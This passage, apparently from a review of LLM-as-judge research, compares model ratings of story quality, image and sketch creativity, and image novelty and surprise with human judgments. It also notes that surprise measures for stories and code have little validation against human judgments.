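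Model judges now agree with people more closely about whole stories than early ones did. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes an early test in which scores from ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 had correlations close to zero with experts' scores, including on originality. In a later test with 200 stories, newer models had fair to moderate agreement with people, and Gemini 3 Flash did best. That test used criteria from narrative theory, so it doesn't show that the newer models can score originality.

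In *How LLMs See Creativity*, Orwig and Beaty (2026) asked six models to rate the creativity of 992 AI-generated images and 1,500 hand-drawn sketches. Correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.57 to 0.68 for the images and from 0.29 to 0.68 for the sketches. Letting models reason before they answered didn't help. Simply measuring how much of a sketch consists of edges gave a correlation of 0.64, higher than five of the six models, which makes the sketch results less impressive. All six models also scored the AI images higher than people did and the sketches lower, although they were told to ignore artistic quality when rating the sketches. An evaluator could use such a judge to rank sketches, but not to compare sketches with polished images.

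#### Surprise

Chhetri and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 score novelty and surprise separately, on 45 images each. After they converted its scores to the human scale, o3 exactly matched the average human rating for 67% of the images on novelty and 13% on surprise. Random guessing among six ratings would match about 17%.

The researchers also gave partial credit for near misses, because a judge that always rated one point too high would never match exactly, even if it ranked the images perfectly. On that measure, o3 scored 90% for novelty and 76% for surprise. A judge that answered 3 every time would score about 65% if the images were spread evenly over the six ratings, so o3's surprise ratings contain some information, but not much. The two scores also come from different kinds of images, since the novelty images came from ordinary collections and an image generator made the surprise ones.

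No automatic measure of surprise in stories has yet matched readers' judgments well across many stories. Measures that compare a story with predicted events look more promising than perplexity, but the studies behind them used only two to about 20 stories each. For code, none of the studies reviewed here compares a surprise score with programmers' reactions. C²-Eval scores a program's surprise by the model's stated confidence, but He and colleagues report human ratings only for open-ended tasks, so this method has no published check against human judgments.
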